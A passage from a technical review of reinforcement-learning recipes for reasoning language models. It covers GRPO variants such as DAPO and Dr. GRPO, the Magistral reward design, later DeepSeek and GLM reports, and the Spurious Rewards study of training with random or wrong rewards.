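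Without dynamic sampling, the length penalty would determine the whole update in such a group. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, but 15 are under 16,384 tokens and one has 18,432. After division by the standard deviation, the long response gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 correct ones. Yu and colleagues introduced the length penalty two rows before dynamic sampling in their table, so some of the eight points they gained by adding dynamic sampling may have come from removing these updates, though we can't tell from the table how many.

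### Rewriting questions to have integer answers

The DAPO recipe also drops the KL penalty and uses only questions with integer answers, two choices the table doesn't list. Yu and colleagues selected or rewrote about 17,000 problems to meet the integer requirement, so they didn't need a model like the one Moonshot trained to recognise equivalent answers.

In one example, the original question asks for the smallest possible value of $x$, which is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. A language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, with $k$, $m$ and $n$ integers, and to ask for $k + m + n$, which is 19.

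This makes checking easy but also changes the problem. The model can now see from the question that the answer contains a square root. The check accepts some wrong answers, such as $10 - 3\sqrt{6}$, whose integers also add up to 19. It can reject a correct answer, such as $11 - \sqrt{24}$, which equals the original answer but has integers that add up to 36. Such cases may be rare in the full dataset, but they show that making a reward easier to compute can change what it rewards.

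### How loss averaging affects length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), released the same month as DAPO, identified a length bias in GRPO's loss. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. Two wrong responses to the same question therefore have equal total influence on the update, whatever their lengths.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so if two incorrect responses to the same question have 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, each token of the longer one gets a fifth of the downward push. Where the two diverge, the update lowers the probability of the shorter path more, so the model shifts towards the longer one. The loss thus favours long errors, although no term in the reward depends on length. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger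 upward push.

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the response's length, and it no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. DAPO's token-level loss also gives every token in a group equal weight, but DAPO still divides advantages by the standard deviation.

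| Choice | Plain GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | Same as GRPO | Reward minus group mean |
| Loss averaging | Within each response, then across responses | Across all tokens in the group | Sum over tokens, divided by a constant |
| Upper clipping limit | Usually 0.2 | 0.28 | Same as the lower limit |
| Unanimous groups | Stay in the batch | Replaced with other groups | Stay in the batch |
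| KL penalty | Yes | No | No |

The length bias may have entered many recipes by accident. The formula for PPO, GRPO's predecessor, does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations did. They speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by length only divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the same division introduces a bias.

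Liu and colleagues tested their correction by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with a 0/1 correctness reward. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on five math tests were much shorter than GRPO's. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning performance held up. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, though the division by length is the obvious cause of the difference in length.

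A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta. Reinforcement learning barely improved it until the researchers had pretrained it further on mathematical text. After that, reward and response length rose together under GRPO, which people often take as a sign that a model is learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length, so at least some of that growth came from GRPO's loss.

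Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias could have contributed to R1-Zero's long responses. But the objective in DeepSeek's R1 paper scores whole responses and does not divide by their length, so whether the bias was present depends on how DeepSeek implemented that objective.

Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to examine the prompt template and the choice of questions. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on the five tests with bare questions and 7.9% with the same questions in DeepSeek's R1 template. After training, runs with no template, the R1 template or Qwen's own template could all reach about 40%. Looking only at the R1 run, reinforcement learning would appear to add about 32 points, but about 25 of those points restore ability that the template had suppressed.

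The template also affected which training questions worked. Narrow question sets led to lower final scores with the R1 template, but the best result with Qwen's template came from training on grade-school problems much easier than the tests. Liu and colleagues infer that when the template suits the model, training mainly reinforces reasoning the model can already do, and the model doesn't need to learn much from the questions.

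The final recipe used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions with Qwen's template. Training took 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the resulting model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 questions. The base model scored 16.7% with the same template.

### What GRPO maximises when it divides by the standard deviation

The other division that Dr. GRPO removes changes how much each question matters. Consider one question with pass rate $p$, and let $R$ be 1 for a correct response $y$ and 0 for a wrong one. The direction that most increases the pass rate is

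$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's responses. Subtracting $p$ changes nothing, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1 and so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero.

In a very large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leaving aside clipping, length averaging and the KL penalty, GRPO's average update is therefore

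$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The two sides are equal because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO with large groups therefore follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the questions. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it follows the gradient of the average pass rate, up to a constant factor. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives this factor as $(G-1)/G$ for finite groups.

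This matters when the model has to trade progress on one question against progress on another, because a given gain in pass rate counts for more on very hard and very easy questions than on those in the middle. Suppose an update can raise one question's pass rate from 50% to 54% or another's from 1% to 2%. The first option adds four times as much to the average pass rate, but it adds only 0.080 to GRPO's objective, while the second adds 0.083. The function is symmetric around 50%, so going from 98% to 99% also adds 0.083.

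Real groups are too small for this formula to hold exactly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) stresses that they only estimate the mean and standard deviation in it. With groups of eight, a question with a 5% pass rate often produces only wrong answers and so no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at this group size, such a question gets 54% of the learning signal that the large-group formula predicts, while a question with a 50% pass rate gets 93%. Progress on the harder question therefore counts about 1.3 times as much as progress on the easier one, instead of about 2.3 times as the formula predicts. Reaching 95% of the predicted signal takes 11 responses for the 50% question and 69 for the 5% one.

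The small constant that programmers usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero can weaken the effect further. Davis and Recht show that as this constant grows, the objective moves back towards the plain pass rate.

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on extreme questions a bias, which it is if the goal is the highest average pass rate. A developer who cares more about problems the model almost never solves might want that weight. Bay and Yearick compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 questions, each represented by an adjustable probability of success. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation didn't include a language model, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show which rule trains a better model.

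### The dispute over the KL penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both drop the KL penalty. In the DAPO paper, Yu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns long reasoning. In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty was meant for training on human preferences, where the learned reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. The penalty keeps the policy near those responses. A rule that compares final answers doesn't depend on this similarity, so it doesn't need the penalty. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

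This second argument is persuasive about whether the reward remains accurate, but less so about behaviour the reward does not measure. Among equally correct responses, the penalty keeps the proportions found in the reference model, so it may preserve useful habits of language and style. Neither DAPO nor Dr. GRPO adds anything else that does this, though R1-Zero's loss of instruction-following ability shows that a very small penalty may not preserve such habits either.

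ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for unusually long training runs, keeps the penalty for moving away from a reference model but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the model moves away and can eventually cancel the gains from better answers. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so it limits how quickly the model changes but not how far it can move from its starting point. DeepSeek similarly replaced the reference every 400 steps when training R1-Zero.

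The starting model may explain part of the disagreement. Staying close to it makes more sense for ProRL, whose starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitating R1, than for DAPO, which starts from a base model that scored near zero on AIME.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, ran a small, direct test of the KL penalty. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, after conventional fine-tuning, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO worked best with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01. A coefficient of 0.04 made accuracy much worse, and values below 0.0075 brought no improvement. With DAPO and only two responses per question, training without the KL penalty went badly.

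These results favour a moderate KL penalty for a model that can already follow instructions, at least when small groups make the updates noisy. They don't show that a 32-billion-parameter base model needs one. The penalty can also be chosen independently of the other settings. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, for example, combines it with a token-level loss like DAPO's.

### Later tests of DAPO

Lian also found that dynamic sampling did not help. With it, accuracy peaked after about 75 steps and then fell below that of a run without it, and each step took over 25% longer. DAPO without dynamic sampling was the best method in the final comparison, scoring 53.3% on the grade-school math test GSM8K against GRPO's 50.8%. That comparison leaves out DAPO with dynamic sampling, so the evidence against dynamic sampling comes only from the Countdown runs.

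Lian explains the poor result by suggesting that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a question, leaving inferior ones to be compared with each other. DAPO instead discards a question's whole group when every response is correct and leaves mixed groups intact. If Lian's code removed individual correct responses, the experiment tested a different and worse method; otherwise, the poor result needs another explanation.

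In Lian's runs, GRPO also gave shorter responses than DAPO, the opposite of the length effect that worried Yu, Liu and their colleagues. Dividing by response length can produce either result, since it favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. The game often requires only a short calculation, so the pressure towards short correct responses may have been stronger. Lian describes some of GRPO's responses as containing almost no reasoning and found that a larger format reward counteracted this.

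*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li et al., 2026) compared GRPO and DAPO on two newer base models, training on the DAPO questions and evaluating on seven math tests. The average score was 33.7% with GRPO and 34.6% with DAPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, and 37.7% with GRPO and 41.5% with DAPO on Qwen3-8B-Base. On AIME 2024, DAPO's gains were about four and six points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. GSPO, another GRPO variant, did as well as DAPO on average without DAPO's changes.

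The smaller gains may be partly due to a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, because DAPO's treatment of length was designed for much longer reasoning. These runs also lasted only 200 steps, so they are a weak test of a method that should help more as more questions become easy. The ScaleRL experiments, published in 2025, tested several of the same choices with far more computation.

Gan and colleagues agree that dynamic sampling helps but argue that it wastes rare correct answers. They prove that on hard questions, removing groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers by a larger factor than it does for correct answers. With eight responses per question and a 10% pass rate, the factors are about 1.92 for wrong answers and 1.00 for correct ones. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of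 building on the few correct ones.

The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The average advantage of wrong answers becomes more negative because dynamic sampling drops the all-wrong groups, whose advantages were zero. The advantages within each mixed group don't change, and they still add up to zero.

Their remedy still raised the averages in their tests, to 39.6% and 46.9%. It doubled the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half the responses to a question were correct. Giving rare successes more weight may help even without dynamic sampling. Applying the same doubling to plain GRPO would test this.

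## Magistral and the open model reports that followed

In June 2025 the French company Mistral released its first reasoning models, Magistral Medium and Magistral Small, and published the weight of every term in the reward used to train them. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Medium as trained "with RL alone", meaning that it was never trained to imitate the chains of thought of an existing reasoning model. The 24-billion-parameter Small was trained to imitate Medium's chains of thought before its own reinforcement learning.

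Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which could already follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model. Training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6%, which is between the two figures DeepSeek has published for R1-Zero.

### The reward, term by term

A Magistral response must start with a tagged reasoning section and contain only one. A math answer must then appear in a box, and a program in a code block that names its language. A response that breaks any of these rules gets 0, with no further grading. A response that follows them gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. If the question, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, the response gets another 0.1. The length penalty has the same shape as DAPO's, but its maximum is 0.1 rather than 1.

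| Response | Format | Correctness | Language | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the question's language | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Correct, in another language | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, in the question's language, at the length limit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, in the question's language | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, in another language | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
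| Correct, without the required tags | 0 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 0 |

The rows for wrong answers assume that these answers can also earn the language bonus, since Mistral does not say that the bonus requires a correct answer. A correct response in the wrong language loses only 0.1. A correct response without the tags earns no reward and scores below a wrong answer that has them, whereas the two would tie under R1-Zero's reward. Among responses in the required format, every correct one scores higher than every wrong one, because the lowest possible score for a correct response is 0.9 and the highest for a wrong one is 0.2. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 did not guarantee this ordering.

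Mistral's early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, so it added the language bonus, an idea from DeepSeek-R1. It also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. A classifier identifies the main language of each part after the software strips out formulas and code. Unlike DeepSeek's word count, this check is all or nothing, so a few foreign words don't reduce the bonus if the classifier still recognises the main language.

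On translated versions of AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish), compared with 73.6% in English. Mistral suggests constraining the language of the reasoning may have caused this gap, but adds that the starting model had a roughly similar gap. Mistral says the language bonus maintained reasoning performance, but gives no scores for a run without it.

In the system prompt, Mistral repeats the format and language requirements and tells the model to be as casual and as long as it wants while thinking. Mistral found that this wording made responses more varied, which improved exploration. The style instruction therefore helped determine which responses the correctness reward scored.

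### The update rule and the length limit

Following DAPO, Mistral modified GRPO to average the loss over all tokens in a group, drop groups that give no learning signal, and raise the upper clipping limit. It adjusted that limit between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep the variety of responses stable. It also removed the KL penalty, because the policy moved far from its starting point anyway and running a reference model took extra compute. In its tests, the penalty mostly hindered training.

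To compute the advantage, Mistral subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, which contains many groups, so small differences in reward within a group stay small. Suppose eight responses are all correct but one is in the wrong language. Before the division, that response has an advantage of −0.0875. If it were in the right language but had a wrong answer, its advantage would be −0.7875, nine times as large. Standard GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, so the advantage would be −2.65 in both cases.

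Mistral compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the minibatch's, and not dividing them at all. It found no significant difference in test performance or in how much longer responses grew. It doesn't report the effect on language consistency, which this arithmetic suggests could be larger.

Mistral trained in stages, and one of its criteria was that responses should keep getting longer, so it raised the length at which its length penalty begins from about 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. It also made the questions harder as the model improved. Mistral planned for the growth in response length, which accounts of reasoning models often describe as something that emerges from reinforcement learning on its own.

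### The two-stage difficulty filter

Mistral began with about 699,000 math problems and trained on about 38,000. Removing incomplete problems, proofs and other questions that were hard to check left 501,000. The difficulty filter removed most of those.

In the first stage, an older chat model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the problems the model never solved and those it usually solved. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning, solely to measure difficulty better. In the second stage, this new model attempted every problem in the original collection 16 times, and Mistral dropped the easiest problems and those still unsolved.

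The second stage keeps hard problems that filtering with the weaker model would have discarded. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it fails all 16 attempts about 44% of the time. If training raises its pass rate to 20%, that chance falls to about 3%.

Mistral also dropped problems where most responses agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, since the key was then probably wrong. This rule can catch real errors, but it also removes problems with correct keys if the model consistently makes the same mistake on them. Similarly, for code data, if known solutions largely agreed on a test's output but none matched the expected one, Mistral changed the expected output to the most common result, though that result could also be wrong.

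Mistral published no run without the filter, the format rule, the language bonus or the length penalty, so the report can't show how much each contributed.

### Reinforcement learning compared with another model's traces

Mistral directly compared three versions of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3. It trained one to imitate Magistral Medium's traces, another with reinforcement learning alone, and a third, which became Magistral Small, with both.

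| Test | Traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.4% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming contests) | 52.2% | 46.4% | 55.8% |

Mistral presents this as contradicting DeepSeek, whose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better through imitation than through reinforcement learning. A likely reason for the disagreement is that DeepSeek started from a base model that scored near zero on AIME, while Mistral started from a model that had already been through instruction training. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter starting checkpoint scored 32.2%. Imitation may matter less when reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already find many correct answers. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was also stronger than Mistral's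 teacher, Magistral Medium.

Combining traces with reinforcement learning gave the best results on most tests, but not when the model answered each AIME 2024 question 64 times and gave its most common answer. There, traces alone scored 90.0%, reinforcement learning alone 86.7%, and the combination 83.3%. Each score differs from the next by one question out of 30, and the combination tied with traces alone on AIME 2025, so this only weakly suggests that the gains in pass@1 came partly from greater consistency.

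Mistral also fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million open-source responses generated by DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning on its hardest questions. The reinforcement learning added more than ten points on AIME 2025 and five on LiveCodeBench, though GPQA fell from 72.9% to 71.0%. The final model roughly matched R1 on math and code. Mistral did not train Magistral Medium this way.

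### Mistral's other experiments

Training the 24-billion-parameter model only on code raised its AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%, and training it only on math raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 38.3%. Some of what the model learns therefore transfers to subjects the reward doesn't check. This might be new reasoning skill or just the habit of reasoning at length in the required format, and the experiment can't separate the two.

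Mistral tried to make the correctness reward more informative by basing it on the share of tests that a program passed. Fewer groups of responses received identical rewards, so the run discarded only about a third as much data. After 250 steps, however, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with the all-or-nothing reward, and the length of its responses had grown more slowly. Mistral suspects that partial credit reinforces incorrect solutions.

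An entropy bonus, which directly rewards varied output, also failed. Variety still fell when the model was trained on math alone, but the same bonus made variety grow out of control when the training data included both math and code. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases.

Magistral Medium is relevant to the dispute over the KL penalty because it shows that a model can keep its ability to follow instructions without one. It was trained with no penalty, and its score on Mistral's version of IF-Eval rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. R1-Zero was trained with a tiny penalty and became worse than its base model at following instructions. This comparison is loose. Starting from an instruction-trained model may have helped Magistral Medium, as may a prompt that makes requests about the form of the response.

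### What later reports disclose

Three later reports describe at least part of a full-scale recipe: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the table, "not disclosed" means the developer's account of reinforcement learning doesn't give the information, so the developer may still have used the supplement.

| Model | Cold-start data | Format | Language | Length | Difficulty filter | Curriculum | KL penalty | Clipping |
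|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* (Medium) | No reasoning traces | 0.1, required for any reward | 0.1 bonus | Up to −0.1 near the limit | Two stages, 16 attempts in each | Harder questions and longer limits in stages | Removed | Upper limit 0.26–0.28 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Examples from specialist models | Tags used; reward not disclosed | Reward; weight not disclosed | Penalty; weight not disclosed | Some agent tasks: at least one success in 100 attempts | Not disclosed | Varies by subject; weak or absent for math | Used; value not disclosed |
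| *GLM-5* | Yes, including reasoning and agent examples | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Hard for the previous model, solvable by stronger ones | Not disclosed | Removed | 0.2 lower, 0.28 upper |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Fine-tuning of each specialist | Tags used; reward not disclosed | Not disclosed | Separate penalty for each reasoning mode | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

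Of the four reports, only Magistral gives enough detail for an outsider to calculate a response's total reward. DeepSeek names three rewards for V3.2's reasoning tasks (outcome, length and language) but doesn't give their weights, so readers can't tell whether poor language consistency could cancel the reward for a correct answer. For V4, DeepSeek says only that the GRPO settings are close to those in its earlier work. Since DeepSeek adapted V3.2's pipeline for V4, V4's specialists may well have had a language reward too.

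### Supplements that became standard

All three later recipes fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek explains why for V3.2, which had to learn to use tools while reasoning. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote prompts that asked the model to do both. The model did so only occasionally, but those responses gave reinforcement learning a behavior to reward.

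Z.ai keeps mistakes in GLM-5's agent training examples but excludes the mistakes from the loss. The model can then learn to recover from an error without learning to make it, which is a more specific lesson than a correctness reward gives.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27.2 billion tokens of output from its own MiMo model before running GRPO experiments. That is about six times the size of DeepSeek's whole distillation dataset for R1. Fine-tuning alone raised the Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 32.0 to 44.6. Xiaomi argues that useful exploration begins with strong task-solving ability.

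Researchers still train some models straight from a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open project from the research institute Ai2, includes a 7-billion-parameter version trained this way so that researchers can study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning.

Difficulty filtering also persists. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai used a difficulty-based curriculum to avoid questions on which every response earns the same reward. For GLM-5, it selected math and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Mistral would have dropped the problems that its own grader never solved. Z.ai can keep such problems because competitors' models have solved them, so it knows they are solvable, which it could not learn from the answer key or GLM-4.7.

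DeepSeek has varied the length penalty to produce different models and modes. It trained Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, on reasoning data alone with a reduced penalty. For V4, it trained separate specialists with different penalties and length limits to create modes that reason for different amounts of time. The most thorough mode also has a prompt with an instruction to use maximum effort.

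### Supplements that developers dropped

Mistral and Z.ai both removed the KL penalty. Z.ai said it did so "to accelerate RL improvement". DeepSeek kept the penalty for V3.2 but varied its strength by subject, and found that math could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

DeepSeek also corrected a flaw in how it estimated the penalty. Under the formula it had used for R1, if a token is now 100 times less likely than in the reference model, the penalty pulls its probability back up with a weight of $(100 - 1)\beta = 99\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. The corrected formula multiplies the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. When those two are equal, the weight falls to $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$. DeepSeek says the old formula's huge weights made training noisy and unstable, so some of the penalty's poor reputation may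 come from how developers calculated it.

V3.2's published loss includes one of Dr. GRPO's two corrections, and GLM-5's includes neither. Both losses still divide by the length of each response, which favours longer responses among the wrong ones. V3.2's no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but GLM-5's does. GLM-5 also uses DAPO's clipping limits, though they may have little effect because Z.ai says that it trains entirely on-policy. The model being updated is then the one that wrote the responses, so the ratio that clipping limits is 1 at the time of the update.

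### New supplements

Several additions deal with a mismatch between the fast software that generates responses and the different software that calculates updates. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token. GLM-5's training ignores tokens for which these probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. V3.2's training ignores below-average responses that the current policy has become much less likely to generate.

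These fixes can affect behaviour as well as stability. During V3.2's training, DeepSeek prevented the model from sampling very unlikely tokens and applied the same restriction when calculating updates. It found that doing both helped keep the model's language consistent, which is also what its language reward is for.

The way training software handles interruptions can affect response length. If it restarts interrupted responses from scratch, short responses are more likely to survive. With a 10% chance of interruption per 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token response finishes without interruption 90% of the time and a 50,000-token one only 59%. Training would then favour short responses even if the reward did not depend on length, so DeepSeek saves V4's unfinished responses and resumes them.

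For requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek now uses models that reason about a response and score it against written criteria. In V4, the model being trained is also the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its responses and its judging together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust with few human annotations, though a model that judges its own work may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Z.ai combines such judges with fixed rules and conventional reward models. It also uses responses written by human experts as examples of style, because optimising on model-written text alone tends to make writing verbose and formulaic.

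The largest change is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model evaluates every token. In GLM-5's final stage, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, its advantage is about +1.10. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05, it is about −2.30. The student gets a separate signal for each token and needs only one response per question, since there is no group to compare it with.

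Z.ai uses earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to recover skills that later training stages had weakened. DeepSeek went further with V4 and replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning. It trained more than ten specialists, then trained a single student to minimise its KL divergence from them. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi also used this method, and its student matched or exceeded the best teacher in most domains.

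The KL divergence is thus used again, but for a different purpose. In distillation, the whole objective is to move the model towards its teachers, and the loss contains no correctness reward. Correctness rewards affect the final model only through the teachers' training, as do any rewards for format, language and length.

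## Spurious Rewards: gains from wrong and random rewards

The recipes so far all keep the correctness reward and vary the other parts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead kept the rest of a recipe fixed and replaced the correctness reward with progressively worse substitutes, ending with a random reward.

### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused base model, with GRPO on a public set of math questions, using no KL penalty. Each run lasted 300 steps, or about a day on eight GPUs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

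| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The final answer matches the known one | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | The answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | The response contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

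The figures have changed between versions of the paper. The gains for true labels and random rewards appear in both the June 2025 version and the abstract of the latest version, from February 2026. The other three gains come from the June 2025 version. The first write-up reported gains of 24.6 points for true labels, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format rewards and 15.8 for random rewards, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the researchers. Format rewards produced a larger gain than random rewards then and produce a smaller one now, so a difference of a few points between two faulty rewards means little. But every faulty reward raised the score by more than 13 points in both sets of figures.

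Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5, and each run eventually gained 15 to 20 points. With a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing any reward. Each step used 64 questions, so on average about one question per step produced a learning signal, and that signal reinforced a response picked by chance. With a probability of zero, no response was ever rewarded, so the model did not change.

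GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises the responses that go unrewarded. When rewards are random, if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded responses doesn't explain the gains.

The gains from incorrect labels are easier to explain. These labels are wrong answers that the model often gives, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many are close to correct, so the reasoning behind them may be largely sound. A response must also state a readable answer to match any label, so this reward partly works as a format reward.

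The results did not carry over to most other models. Ai2's OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true labels. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with true labels and majority vote, but random and incorrect rewards either had little effect or made it worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random and incorrect rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. Since the same reward can help one model and harm another, the explanation must involve how the models differed before this training.

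### Reasoning in Python without running it

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and then the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

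Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with any of the faulty rewards made code more common. The share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps for most of these rewards, and more gradually to 95.6% for random rewards.

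More frequent use of code could explain roughly 10 of the 21 points that random rewards added. If the share of responses with code rose from 65% to 95.6% and accuracy with and without code stayed fixed, the score would rise to about 59.5%. This estimate is crude because the questions that the model at first answered without code may differ from the others.

Shao and colleagues also tracked individual questions through the first 150 steps of the random-reward run. On questions where the model switched from plain language to code, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On questions where it used code both before and after, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%. Random rewards apparently led the model to use code more often but not more skillfully.

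Other behaviors probably contribute too. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, but their responses with code often avoid repetition. Rewarding responses only for not repeating any string more than ten times also improved these models.

To test whether code reasoning causes the gains, Shao and colleagues made models begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. But it lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and even Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Prompting a model to use code therefore helps only if the model reasons well in code.

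Spurious Rewards also reports the reverse test, which rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. Incorrect labels still worked as well as before on MATH-500, but less well on harder benchmarks. True labels still produced gains.

The same effect appears in a fine-tuned variant of OLMo2-7B that is less accurate when it writes code. It wrote code in 98% of its responses, and only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its plain-language responses. Format and incorrect rewards alone made it worse. When the reward also excluded Python, the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, even though the added condition contained no information about any answer.

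### How clipping can turn noise into a push

This still doesn't explain why random rewards would favour code. The reward is independent of the response, so a response with code is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Without clipping, the average update is zero.

Shao and colleagues trace the push to how GRPO reuses its samples. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 responses, and training processed them in eight portions, updating the model after each. The model had not yet changed when training processed the first portion, so every token's probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. After the first update, the ratios began to move away from 1.

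Suppose a token's ratio has drifted up to 1.3, with the limit at 1.2. If its response has a positive advantage, clipping removes the token's contribution, because the update would push the ratio further out. If the advantage is negative, the contribution stays, because it would pull the ratio back. Averaged over coin flips, the result is a downward push. At a ratio of 0.7 the opposite happens, and the average push is upward. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average update for a token with ratio $\rho$ is

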